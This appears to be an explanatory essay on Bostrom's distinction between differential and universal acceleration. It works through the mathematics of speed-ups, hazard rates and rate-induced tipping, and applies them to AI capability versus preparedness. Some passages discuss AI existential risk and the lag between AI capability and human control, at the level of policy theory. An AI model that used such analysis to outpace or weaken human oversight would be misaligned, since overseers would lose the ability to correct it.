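# Differential and universal acceleration: why relative speed matters for AI and cognitive enhancement

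## The question Bostrom asked about speed

Differential acceleration is a speed-up of one process relative to another. Universal acceleration is an imagined speed-up of every process by the same factor. Only differential acceleration can alter the course of events, because speeding everything up equally just makes the same events happen sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *The strategic picture*, chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014, pp. 233–236), while trying to decide whether smarter humans would make the arrival of very advanced AI safer or more dangerous.

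In this literature, a superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. One might arise through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. Bostrom counted its arrival as an existential risk. Twelve years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), he had limited that term to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his examples was a machine that is given a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked.

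That definition excludes a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, horrible as it would be, because humanity could recover. A permanent failure to develop technology does count, because most of what humanity might have become would be lost. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore cannot treat stopping for good as the safe choice, and has to think instead about how fast and in what order technologies are developed.

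### Smarter people on both sides of the problem

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Alignment research tries to make them do what their developers and users intend. Bostrom called this task the control problem in 2014, when the word "alignment" was only coming into use. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes an early statement from that year by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wanted the field to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Soon afterwards, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein applied "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Both formulations require more than obedience to a user, and Nielsen points out that people disagree about what human values and interests are.

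Cognitive enhancement is any means of raising human intellectual ability. Bostrom's main example in *The strategic picture* is genetic selection, but he notes that most of his remarks apply equally to non-biological ways of making people better at finding things out, individually or collectively. Smarter people would be more likely to solve the control problem, but they would also build machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to solve it. Bostrom thought that a rise in either the average or the upper range of human ability would probably speed up technology across the board, including research on both building AI and controlling it. The question is what the net effect would be.

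Bostrom poses the question from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts everybody equally, whenever they live, and places great value on creating new lives worth living. The person-affecting perspective considers only people who already exist or who will exist whatever one decides. If most of the value at stake lies in a very long future, a few decades of delay matter little from the impersonal perspective, so long as they improve the odds of reaching that future. Delay matters more from the person-affecting perspective, because people alive now may not live that long.

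In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyzes the person-affecting side. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In an opening note, he explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". The 2026 models therefore do not revise the 2014 argument, which concerns the risk to humanity's whole future.

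### An accelerator that changes nothing

To find the net effect, Bostrom starts in *The strategic picture* from a limiting case, a "universal accelerator" that speeds up literally everything. If it doubled every rate, a twenty-year research programme would take ten years by a clock outside the world. Inside the world, the Earth would still circle the Sun twenty times before the programme ended, the researchers would still age by twenty years, and rival laboratories would still do the same amount of work. Alignment research that would have come too late at the old speed would still come too late. Bostrom describes the result as an arbitrary rescaling of the time metric, with no qualitative change in observed outcomes.

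In an endnote, Bostrom cautions against concluding that an undetectable speed-up is a meaningless idea, and he cites a 1969 paper by the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Shoemaker imagined a world of three regions that each freeze completely for a year at a time, one every third year, another every fourth and the last every fifth. The inhabitants can watch their neighbours freeze, and from the pattern they can infer that the whole world freezes every sixtieth year, though nobody can observe it. So people might have indirect grounds for believing something about time that leaves no direct trace, and a universal speed-up may be a meaningful hypothesis. The argument about enhancement doesn't depend on settling this, because it needs only the weaker claim that such a speed-up would not change the course of events.

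Cognitive enhancement does not accelerate everything, since smarter people do not make asteroids arrive sooner or the seasons change faster. If enhancement literally "speeds everything up", it is irrelevant to the outcome. A more sensible reading is that enhancement speeds some things up more than others, but that claim is incomplete until someone specifies which. Bostrom therefore turned to the rate of one type of process relative to another, and introduced the phrase "differential acceleration" at this point.

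### A lever on history

Bostrom's first attempt to say what speeds up relative to what is an imaginary lever called the "macro-structural development accelerator". It changes how fast large features of the human condition develop, such as technology, political structure and culture, while small-scale human life goes on at its usual pace. In *The strategic picture*, Bostrom first asks the reader to pull the lever in the slow direction. Inventions then come less often, fundamental changes in politics and culture become rarer and less abrupt, and more generations live and die before an era ends. A person could grow old and see little change in the basic structure of life.

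Bostrom thinks that most of human existence was like this. Fifty thousand years ago, he suggests, a whole millennium might have passed without one significant invention, any noticeable growth in knowledge or any political change of global meaning. Yet people were still being born, quarrelling and dying at a reasonable rate, and the average person's day in the Pleistocene may have been more eventful than a day now. Bostrom offers no measurements for this illustration, but the contrast is familiar. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) had written that for most of history technological development was too slow for anyone to notice. He quoted the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found dynastic dreams of triumph and ruin in the records of the first stratified societies, but no hint that material conditions might change for either the masses or the rulers.

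Differential acceleration can matter because it changes how much history happens within a lifetime. A universal speed-up cannot, because it speeds up lives and events equally. A generation that faces ten dangerous inventions is in a different position from a generation that faces one, even if the same inventions are eventually made in both cases.

Bostrom used the lever to ask whether humanity should want its history to go faster. He distinguished dangers that build up with time from dangers tied to particular transitions, and concluded that speed matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when the critical transitions come. In another endnote he explains that preparedness means how favourable conditions actually are and how well placed the key decision-makers are to act, rather than how much effort people have put into preparing.

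Universal acceleration doesn't resolve the puzzle about AI, because it speeds up technology and institutions together and, within technology, dangerous and protective work together. If cognitive enhancement did only this, capabilities research and alignment research would speed up equally, and the same intellectual progress would take place in fewer years. Bostrom recognised this and asked whether enhancement would favour one of the two. He tentatively thought it would favour work on the control problem.

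### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom was advising policymakers about relative speeds well before 2014. In the 2002 paper, he argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal with others, such as machines that copy themselves in the natural environment. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which meant trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and hasten that of beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

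In biotechnology, Bostrom argued, governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as they can. In nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, he thought defences should be in place before many independent powers acquire the means of attack. He wrote that a development that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it and gains an advantage over its potential enemies. The neutral case is a small-scale version of the universal accelerator, since both sides speed up and neither gains an advantage.

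One might object that all this is futile because if a technology is possible, somebody will build it, and one country's restraint changes only who does. Bostrom concedes much of this. In *The Future of Humanity* he had formulated the technological completion conjecture, which holds that as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that even neglected capabilities come within reach, either because researchers arrive at them indirectly or because instruments and general understanding improve until a tiny effort is enough.

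Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be consistent with physical law but too hard to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues around it. In *The strategic picture*, he compares the possible capabilities to the space inside a large but finite box, and research to sand poured into it. How the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

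Bostrom gives two reasons why the conjecture, even if true, does not make attempts to steer research futile. First, the conjecture assumes that research continues, and research might stop before every possible technology has been developed, most obviously because of a catastrophe. Second, the order in which technologies are developed still matters. A technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funding decisions can change all three. A vaccine developed ten years before a weaponised virus saves people who would die if it were developed ten years after the virus. Bostrom also remarks that scientists who call it futile to cut research funding almost never call it futile to increase it, though the argument seems to apply to both.

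The 2014 version of the principle comes directly after this reply. It holds that policymakers should slow dangerous and harmful technologies, "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. The earlier version concerned the implementation of technologies, while this one concerns their development, so policymakers would intervene earlier, closer to the research stage. The principle now also mentions existential risk explicitly and covers natural as well as man-made dangers. Bostrom adds that one can judge a policy by how much of a differential advantage it gives desired forms of technology over undesired ones.

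The principle alone does not determine which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. In 2002, for example, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with everything else, nanotechnology in particular. Nielsen calls the passage remarkable and suspects that few people today would put work on superintelligence in that category. He wonders whether people simply sort technologies according to whichever danger they are talking about at the time.

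By 2014 Bostrom still made his argument about the order in which technologies should arrive, but he had become much more doubtful about haste. He wrote in *The strategic picture* that if superintelligence comes first, humanity faces only the risks of superintelligence, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces its risks and then those of superintelligence. But this favours hurrying only if superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. Bostrom saw strong reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades, chiefly because researchers would have longer to work on the control problem. He also mentioned a case for the opposite order, in which an easier challenge such as nanotechnology comes first and forces humanity to build better institutions before the harder one arrives.

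### A recommendation and a description

Differential technological development is a recommendation, whereas differential acceleration describes what happens to rates of progress. A drug that doubled the productivity of capabilities researchers without affecting anyone else's would cause differential acceleration, though nobody following Bostrom's principle would want it. The same holds for unplanned speed-ups, such as one caused by cheaper computers.

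Writers have not always distinguished between the two. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the principle to "differential intellectual progress" to include philosophical and scientific work that is not technology in the narrow sense. Applied to AI, their version means that safety should progress faster than capability, so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones. A guide to these terms by the research group Convergence Analysis proposes the wider term "differential progress", which also covers political and social change, and defines it as giving priority to developments that reduce risk over those that increase it. In a footnote, the guide's author treats the term as the name of a principle or action but also accepts its use for the resulting outcome. This second usage is close to differential acceleration, but it includes a judgement about which developments are risky.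 The word "progress" adds to the confusion because it suggests improvement, and Bostrom had preferred "technological development" for that reason.

A person can accept every descriptive claim about relative speeds and still reject what Bostrom's principle recommends in a given case. Convergence Analysis give the example of a technology that is very slightly risky and would greatly improve the lives of people now alive. Delaying it would satisfy the principle but might still be a mistake. Applying the principle, however, requires descriptive claims. To determine whether it favours cognitive enhancement, we first have to estimate how much faster capabilities research and alignment research would each go if the researchers were smarter.

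## The mathematics of uniform and unequal speed-ups

Bostrom described his universal accelerator in words. A few lines of calculus prove that it changes nothing and show which assumptions that conclusion depends on. The same method shows what happens when AI capability and preparedness speed up by different factors.

### Same path, different dates

Let x stand for the state of the world, or of whatever part of it is of interest. It can be a single number or a long list of numbers, such as the population, the speed of computers and the number of alignment researchers. Suppose that the present state alone determines how fast each of these numbers is changing. In symbols,

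x′ = f(x),

where x′ is the rate of change of x, and f is the rule that gives this rate for every possible state. A starting state and the rule f together fix the whole later history, x(t).

Multiplying f by a constant k makes everything happen k times as fast. The new history, y(t), must satisfy y′ = k f(y) and start from the same state as the old one. The old history played at k times the speed, y(t) = x(kt), meets both conditions. By the chain rule, y′(t) = k x′(kt). Under the old rule, x′(kt) = f(x(kt)), which is f(y(t)), so y′ = k f(y). The starting states also match, since y(0) = x(0). If f is smooth enough, only one history fits a given rule and starting state, so the accelerated world passes through the same states as the old one in the same order. With k = 2, it reaches the old world's year-20 state in year 10.

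The factor k doesn't have to be constant. *Blowing-up Nonautonomous Vector Fields* (2020) replaces it with any positive function of the state, and the paths still coincide. This is because f acts like an arrow at each state, with its direction showing where the world goes next and its length showing how fast. Multiplying f by a positive number changes the arrow's length but not its direction. History could therefore move quickly through one era and slowly through the next without leaving its path, as long as everything sped up and slowed down together. The factor must be positive because a negative one would reverse the arrow and run history backwards. The definition of a time reparameterization in *(Non)Invariance of dynamical quantities for orbit equivalent flows* (2010) excludes that case by requiring both histories to follow the path in the same direction.

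The converse is more useful for the question about AI. According to *Orbital reducibility and a generalization of lambda symmetries* (2012), two rules produce the same paths, away from points where nothing moves, only if one rule is the other multiplied by a common factor. Doubling one component of f while leaving another unchanged does not multiply f by a common factor. If both components were nonzero, the arrow now points in a different direction and the world takes a different path, though not necessarily a worse one.

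### Adding the chance of catastrophe

The equation so far does not account for chance. To include it, let h(x) be the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving a short interval dt is about 1 − h dt. Multiplying these probabilities over many short intervals gives a probability of e^(−H) of surviving the whole period, where H is the integral of h over that period.

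Suppose that x is a single number that rises steadily from a to b, as AI capability might. Since x moves at speed f(x), it takes a time of dx/f(x) to cross a small stretch dx. The total hazard on the way from a to b is therefore

H = ∫ h(x)/f(x) dx, taken from a to b.

If both h and f double, the factor of two cancels and H is unchanged. This is universal acceleration, in which the dangers speed up along with everything else. If only f doubles, H falls by half, because the world spends half as long exposed to the danger. If only h doubles, H doubles.

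Suppose AI capability grows by 10 units a year from zero towards a threshold of 100, while a background danger carries a constant hazard of 1% a year. Reaching the threshold takes ten years, so H is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe before then is 9.5%. If capability grows twice as fast and the hazard stays the same, reaching the threshold takes five years and the chance falls to 4.9%. If the hazard also doubles, the chance returns to 9.5%.

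This calculation covers only what Bostrom calls state risk, which builds up with time, and it has only one changing variable. When there are two, speeding up only one changes the path they take together, so h takes different values along the way and dividing by k no longer gives the answer. The next calculation therefore follows both variables.

### Capability against preparedness

Suppose capability still grows at 10 units a year towards the threshold of 100, and preparedness, S, also starts at zero and grows at 4 units a year. When capability reaches the threshold, humanity faces a single risk of catastrophe equal to e^(−S/40), with S taken at that moment. Bostrom calls this a step risk. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured AI capability or preparedness in such units, and the risks below are not forecasts.

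Capability arrives after ten years. By then S is 40 and the risk is e^(−1), or 37%. The table shows the effect of changing the two speeds.

| Change | Capability per year | Preparedness per year | Years to threshold | S on arrival | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 37% |
| Both double | 20 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 37% |
| Capability doubles | 20 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 61% |
| Capability doubles, preparedness rises by half | 20 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
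| Capability doubles, preparedness triples | 20 | 12 | 5 | 60 | 22% |
| Preparedness doubles | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 14% |

Doubling both speeds halves the time available and doubles the work done each year, so people arrive exactly as well prepared as before. Doubling the speed of capability work alone leaves them half as well prepared. The case in which the speed of safety work rises by half is easier to misread. Everybody working on safety is 50% more productive, and each annual review would show record progress, yet the risk rises by ten percentage points because the extra productivity doesn't make up for the lost time.

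In general, if capability speeds up by a factor k and preparedness by a factor j, S on arrival is 40j/k and the risk is e^(−j/k). Because the risk depends only on the ratio of the two factors, an enhancement lowers it if j is greater than k and raises it if j is smaller, however large the factors are. This result and the order of the six cases would be the same for any formula in which risk falls as preparedness rises, although the percentages would differ.

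Suppose humanity already has 20 units of preparedness when the acceleration begins, rather than zero. The original speeds then give S = 60 and a risk of 22%, while doubling only the speed of capability growth gives S = 40 and a risk of 37%. Accelerators change rates but not existing stocks, so the initial stock makes the increase in risk smaller without eliminating it. The break-even point is still j = k.

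A more serious objection is that people learn how to control AI systems partly by working with them, so faster capability growth would itself produce some preparedness. Suppose half of the preparedness in the original case comes with time, at 2 units a year, and half comes from experience, at 0.2 units per unit of capability. At the original speeds, S is still 40. If only capability growth doubles in speed, time adds 10 units over the five years available and experience still adds 20, for a total of 30 and a risk of 47%. If all preparedness came from experience, doubling the speed of capability growth alone would not raise the risk in this model. The effect of a speed-up therefore depends a good deal on whether safety work has to wait for the systems it is about, which the arithmetic can't settle.

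### When the rate alone tips a system

In the example, both variables grow in straight lines. Many real systems instead have a stable state to which they return after a disturbance. When conditions change, the stable state moves and the system has to follow it. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes rate-induced tipping, in which the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow. Its examples include a simple energy-balance model of the global climate. Rate-induced tipping differs from tipping caused by random shocks, and from tipping in which a change of conditions destroys the stable state. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state exists throughout.

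This is like a ball resting in a valley while the whole landscape slides sideways. The ball rolls along with the valley floor if the landscape slides slowly, but if it slides fast, the ball stays roughly where it was and a ridge passes underneath it. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) uses much the same image of a landscape that shifts while the system stays put. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) gives the example of some nerve cells, which adjust to a voltage that rises slowly, even to very high levels, but fire if it rises quickly enough.

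The simplest equation that behaves this way, adapted from the first example in Ashwin and colleagues, is

x′ = (x + rt)² − m,

where m is a positive constant and r is the speed at which conditions drift. With no drift, x has a stable resting point at −√m and an unstable one at +√m. Anything that starts below +√m settles at −√m, and anything that starts above it runs away to infinity. With drift, both resting points slide downwards at speed r, and the distance between them never changes. A snapshot at any date would show a healthy stable state.

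To find out whether x can follow, measure its position relative to the moving landscape by setting y = x + rt. Since y′ = x′ + r, the equation becomes

y′ = y² − (m − r).

If r is less than m, this equation has a stable resting point at −√(m − r), so x follows a fixed distance behind the stable state. As r increases, the stable and unstable points move towards each other, and they meet at the critical rate, r = m. If r is greater than m, y² − (m − r) is positive for every y, so y increases without limit wherever it starts.

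If the system's own dynamics speed up by a factor k while the drift stays the same, the equation for y becomes y′ = k(y² − m) + r, which equals k(y² − (m − r/k)). The stable state survives as long as r stays below km, so a system that reacts twice as fast can tolerate twice the drift. If the drift also speeds up by k, the last term becomes kr and the right-hand side becomes k(y² − (m − r)). The stable state then survives as long as r, the original drift, stays below m. This is the same condition as without any speed-up, as follows from the first proof.

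Wieczorek and colleagues write the general case as x′ = f(x, Λ(rt)), where Λ is the path that outside conditions follow and r is how fast they follow it. Measuring time by the progress of those conditions, with τ = rt, turns the equation into dx/dτ = f(x, Λ(τ))/r. The conditions now follow the same path in τ at every r, and r affects only how much the system can change along the way. Universal acceleration multiplies both f and r by the same factor k, which leaves f/r unchanged, so only differential acceleration alters the equation.

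The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. In the simple equation, a system that starts on the unstable side of the midpoint, at a position y₀ between zero and √m, escapes if r exceeds m − y₀². With m = 1 and y₀ = 0.5, the limit falls from 1 to 0.75. A disturbance that would be harmless in a steady environment can therefore reduce the rate of change the system can withstand.

Recent work in ecology has extended the result to extinction. In the two-population model of *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), both populations keep up when the rate parameter is 0.01 and die out when it is 0.03. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) proves that, if a habitat moves far enough, the speed of the move can determine whether a population survives.

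The habitat study leaves open when such a system has a single critical rate, below which it keeps up with changing conditions and above which it tips. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) notes that the traditional, simplest examples have one, and goes on to systems whose boundary between keeping up and tipping can be fractal, with safe and unsafe rates interleaved at ever finer scales. In a system with a fractal boundary, slowing the change slightly might make things worse. However, Wieczorek and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of stable states, a system keeps up if conditions change slowly enough.

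Passing through dangerous conditions quickly is sometimes safer. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) mentions safe overshoot, in which conditions pass a dangerous threshold and come back before the system has had time to tip. The same work points out that when outside conditions change rapidly, early warnings depend on knowing how those conditions will develop, not just the current state and trend.

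These models of climates, populations and nerves show that a system can fail because of speed alone, even when it could have adapted to each change given more time. They do not describe governments or research laboratories, and mathematics alone cannot establish whether a given human institution has a critical rate or what that rate might be.

### Lagging behind and falling further behind

Ashwin and colleagues also analyse a simpler linear model, which shows that, contrary to a common assumption, a slow institution need not keep falling further behind. For example, a regulator's rules might need to move by 4 units a year to keep pace with technology, while the regulator closes the gap between the actual and ideal rules at a rate of 20% a year. When the gap is small, the rules change slowly and fall further behind. They change faster as the gap grows, and at a gap of 20 units they move by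 4 units a year, as fast as the target. The lag then stays at 20 units. In general, it settles at r/a, where r is the target's speed and a is the rate of correction.

In this model the system tips if the lag exceeds a fixed tolerance, which Ashwin and colleagues call the tipping radius. Suppose the regulator's tolerance is 30 units and the lag is 20, so the system does not tip. If the target moves twice as fast and the regulator reacts no faster, the lag grows toward 40 and the system tips when it passes 30. If both speeds double, the lag is still 20.

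The relevant speed is how fast the target moves, not how fast the conditions driving it change. Wieczorek and colleagues stress that tipping can occur even when outside conditions change more slowly than the system recovers, because a small change in conditions may move the stable state a long way. Technology that advances at a modest pace could still change the right policy abruptly, for example if one new ability made an existing safeguard useless.

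A response can be slower than the change it responds to without falling further and further behind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw this distinction for AI. They define control lag as the condition in which the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. They separately define a capability–control gap, G, as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to keep them under control. This gap widens when capabilities grow faster than that capacity, which control lag alone does not imply.

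For example, suppose developers release an update every six months, each adding 5 units of capability, and safety teams take two years to bring each one under control, four times the interval between updates. If the teams can work on several updates at once, then after the first two years they finish one every six months, just as the next comes out, and capability stays 20 units ahead. The gap can also widen even when the response is fast. If developers add 10 units once a year and safety teams respond within a month, but each response covers only 4 of the 10 units, the gap grows by 6 units every year.

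Response time measures delay, whereas the gap between capability and control depends on how much institutions get done. A fixed delay produces a widening gap if capability growth is accelerating. For example, if capability doubles every year and control always trails by two years, control covers a quarter of current capability, and the uncovered three quarters also doubles every year. Evidence that institutions take years to react is therefore not enough to show that they are falling further behind without also knowing how much they accomplish each year and whether the pace of change is steady.

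A gap can widen faster without ending up larger. Suppose capability and preparedness in the earlier example are measured in the same units, so that one can be subtracted from the other. The gap then grows by 6 units a year for ten years and is 60 units when capability reaches the threshold. If both speeds double, the gap grows by 12 units a year, but capability reaches the threshold in five years, so the gap at that point is still 60 units.

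The subtraction is also hard to justify. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that capability and control have no agreed common scale, and that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, so they treat G as conceptual shorthand. They would usually keep a separate requirement for each kind of failure, because improvements in some safeguards can mask a fatal weakness in another when all are combined into a single score. The direction of the gap also doesn't show whether people are safe. A widening gap can stay within a comfortable margin for some time, a constant one may already be dangerous, and a narrowing one may still be too wide.

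Suppose developers in the two-year delay example double their pace and release an update every three months. Capability stays 20 units ahead if the delay shrinks to one year, but ends up 40 units ahead if the delay remains two years. Which happens depends on what people are doing during those two years and whether any of it can be done faster.

### Clocks that nobody can speed up

The proof at the start assumed that the rate of change depends only on the state of the world, not on the date. If the date matters, the rule becomes x′ = f(x, t), and replaying the old history at k times the speed requires y′ = k f(y, kt). Everything that was due in year 20 then has to happen in year 20/k. This is possible with an imaginary accelerator, but no drug, computer or educational reform can bring everything forward in this way.

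Asteroids are the clearest case, since a faster civilisation meets fewer of them on the way to any given level of technology: in the hazard integral, f rises while h stays the same. If the background danger of 1% a year in the earlier calculation came from outside sources like these, doubling the pace of development would cut the cumulative risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. If it came from the civilisation's own activity, such as laboratory accidents, a faster pace might well raise h along with f, and the reduction would disappear.

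Human lifespans don't shrink when research speeds up. If research went twice as fast, someone with thirty years left to live would see sixty years' worth of discoveries. They might get a cure in time, but they might also live through twice as many upheavals. This matters especially from the person-affecting perspective. Faster research doesn't speed up chemical reactions either. At a given temperature, a cell culture grows and concrete hardens at the same rate however intelligent the people waiting are. Cleverer people may find new methods that avoid some of these waits, but other waits are unavoidable.

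Discounting by calendar date introduces another clock, because the value people place on an outcome then depends on when it arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit worth a dollar on arrival is worth 74 cents today if it comes in ten years and 86 cents if it comes in five. Strictly speaking, the invariance still holds, since the same events occur in the same order, but a person who discounts this way will prefer the faster of two histories that differ only in their dates.

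*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) examines what happens when computation speeds up and much else does not. Signals, for instance, still can't travel faster than light. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a message delay of a fifth of a second as more than two days. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* makes a similar point about an imaginary room in which a researcher can do a long stretch of work while little time passes outside. The researcher soon needs only to send one email or order one set of supplies to finish the project, but has to wait up to a year to do so.

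Sienicki and Sienicki observe that finishing one task faster need not shorten the whole development cycle, since experiments, hardware production, access to data, computing budgets and organisational decisions may remain bottlenecks. On preparedness, Forethought's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* warns of changes on a timescale much shorter than human institutions are designed for. Capability and preparedness therefore both depend partly on processes that do not speed up with the rest, so any real "general" speed-up is differential.

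In the same example, suppose that 1 of the 4 units of preparedness gained each year comes from processes that nobody can speed up, such as trials that must run for a fixed period. If an enhancement doubles the speed of everything else, capability grows by 20 units a year and preparedness by 7, so S on arrival is 35 and the risk rises from 37% to 42%. This happens even though the people who introduced the enhancement may have meant it to help both sides equally. Now suppose instead that 4 of the 10 units of capability depend on building chip factories at a fixed pace. The same enhancement raises capability growth to 16 units a year and preparedness growth to 8. The threshold is then a little over six years away, S on arrival is 50, and the risk falls from 37% to 29%.

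This is a version of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. With both obstacles in place, the risk is 33%, slightly lower than with no enhancement, but only because the fixed share of capability growth (40%) is larger than the fixed share of preparedness growth (25%). If those shares were swapped, the same enhancement would raise the risk.

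## Whether faster history is safer

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares state risks with step risks to assess whether humanity should want its history to go faster.

### The parapet and the minefield

A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. In Bostrom's example, a soldier who pokes his head above a parapet is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps it there. Most natural dangers work this way, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and naturally arising pandemics. Some man-made dangers do too. As long as armed states answer to no higher authority, every year carries some chance of nuclear war.

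A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition is over. Running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger, because a mine goes off however briefly someone steps on it. Mapping the mines would help, but it has to be done before the crossing. Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if AI reached that level quickly. The outcome would then depend on what people had prepared, and it might hardly matter whether the rise took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

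State risks are a reason to hurry only if humanity has a realistic prospect of reaching a later era in which existential risk is much lower. Hurrying into an era that is just as dangerous would not make humanity safer.

According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, step risks create no general presumption for or against postponing a transition or drawing it out. Bostrom says that if a coming step were certain to be fatal, humanity should slow history down, or even reverse it, so that more generations could live before the end, but he considers such certainty too pessimistic. If humanity might survive the step, the choice depends on whether people would use the extra time to prepare.

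Bostrom argues for delay by comparing the two risks. If technology had stayed as it was in 2014, he thought, an existential catastrophe within ten years would have been very unlikely. Postponing later developments by a decade would therefore add little state risk and might considerably reduce future step risks. He gave no figures, and he limited the claim to delays when state risk is low. A ten-year delay would add more state risk in a world where many small groups could make a deadly virus.

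He expected extra time to make superintelligence safer partly because the control problem was a young subject. Most of the best ideas about it were no more than about a decade old, and several had appeared while he was writing the book. He also mentioned slower trends outside the field, such as declining violence, closer political integration, better nutrition and wider access to education. He acknowledged that how much these trends count depends on how optimistic one is about them. Some developments could either increase or reduce safety. Better surveillance and lie detection might help governments cooperate and catch terrorists, but they might also allow a totalitarian regime to last forever.

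### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Waiting adds to state risk, and other dangerous technologies may also arrive in the meantime. Bostrom argues for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology because superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but not vice versa. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people and be better at recognising when a technology needs precautions. If it also left the world with a single highest decision-making authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, there would be no rival powers to fight wars or race to build weapons.

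If an earlier transition has a probability p of catastrophe and a later one has a probability q, the total risk is p + (1 − p)q, since humanity faces the later transition only if it survives the earlier one. Suppose superintelligence carries a risk of 30% and nanotechnology a risk of 10%. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the nanotechnology risk, and the total is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 10% + 0.9 × 30%, or 37%. Developing superintelligence first is therefore safer, even though it is three times as dangerous as nanotechnology.

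In an endnote, Bostrom points out that hurrying superintelligence helps against other transition risks only if it changes the order in which the technologies arrive. If superintelligence is twenty years away and nanotechnology thirty, bringing superintelligence forward by five years removes no nanotechnology risk and takes away five years of preparation. Only differential acceleration can move superintelligence ahead of a technology that would otherwise have come first.

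As Bostrom recognised, the argument can fail if superintelligence becomes safer to build over time, but the risk has to fall far enough. In the example, developing nanotechnology first becomes safer once waiting has reduced the risk from superintelligence to 22%, because 10% + 0.9 × 22% is just under 30%. If the risk fell by one percentage point a year, this would take eight years. But if nanotechnology carried a risk of 40%, no amount of progress on alignment would be enough, since nanotechnology alone would be more dangerous than building superintelligence immediately.

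Nanotechnology could prompt better institutions, but it could also supply much faster computers. Bostrom thought that faster computers would probably make superintelligence more dangerous, because they would bring it sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked.

### McAleese's calculation

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, quantified both sides of the trade-off. He first estimated how likely a superintelligence built that year would be to cause an existential catastrophe. With no alignment work, he thought, the probability might be 90% or more. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10%, assuming humanity would make serious efforts to reduce it. Since researchers had done only limited alignment work by 2022, McAleese chose 50%, a figure between the two.

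He then guessed that each year of alignment research would lower this risk by about one percentage point, so that researchers would solve the problem in about fifty years. He expected them to run out of easy ideas, which would slow progress, but he expected their numbers to grow and their work to become more relevant as the design of the first superintelligence became clearer. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. He called both estimates very uncertain, but thought they needed to be right only to within a factor of ten, because existential risks differ from one another by much more than that.

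McAleese used Ord's estimates of the other risks to work out how much risk waiting adds. All natural risks together are about 1 in 10,000 a century, or 0.0001% a year. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove 10,000 times as much risk as it added. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each add about 1 in 1,000 a century. They bring state risk to about 0.003% a year, which is still about 300 times smaller than the risk that a year of alignment research would remove.

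McAleese wrote that, on these figures, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk. A thousand years at 0.003% a year would add only about 3%. But on his own schedule the AI risk reaches zero after fifty years, so waiting another 950 years would bring no benefit.

The comparison seemed much closer to McAleese once he added step risks from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for this century were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks. Together these make about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese thought hurrying superintelligence might reduce total risk if the other step risks were larger than the AI risk or were growing.

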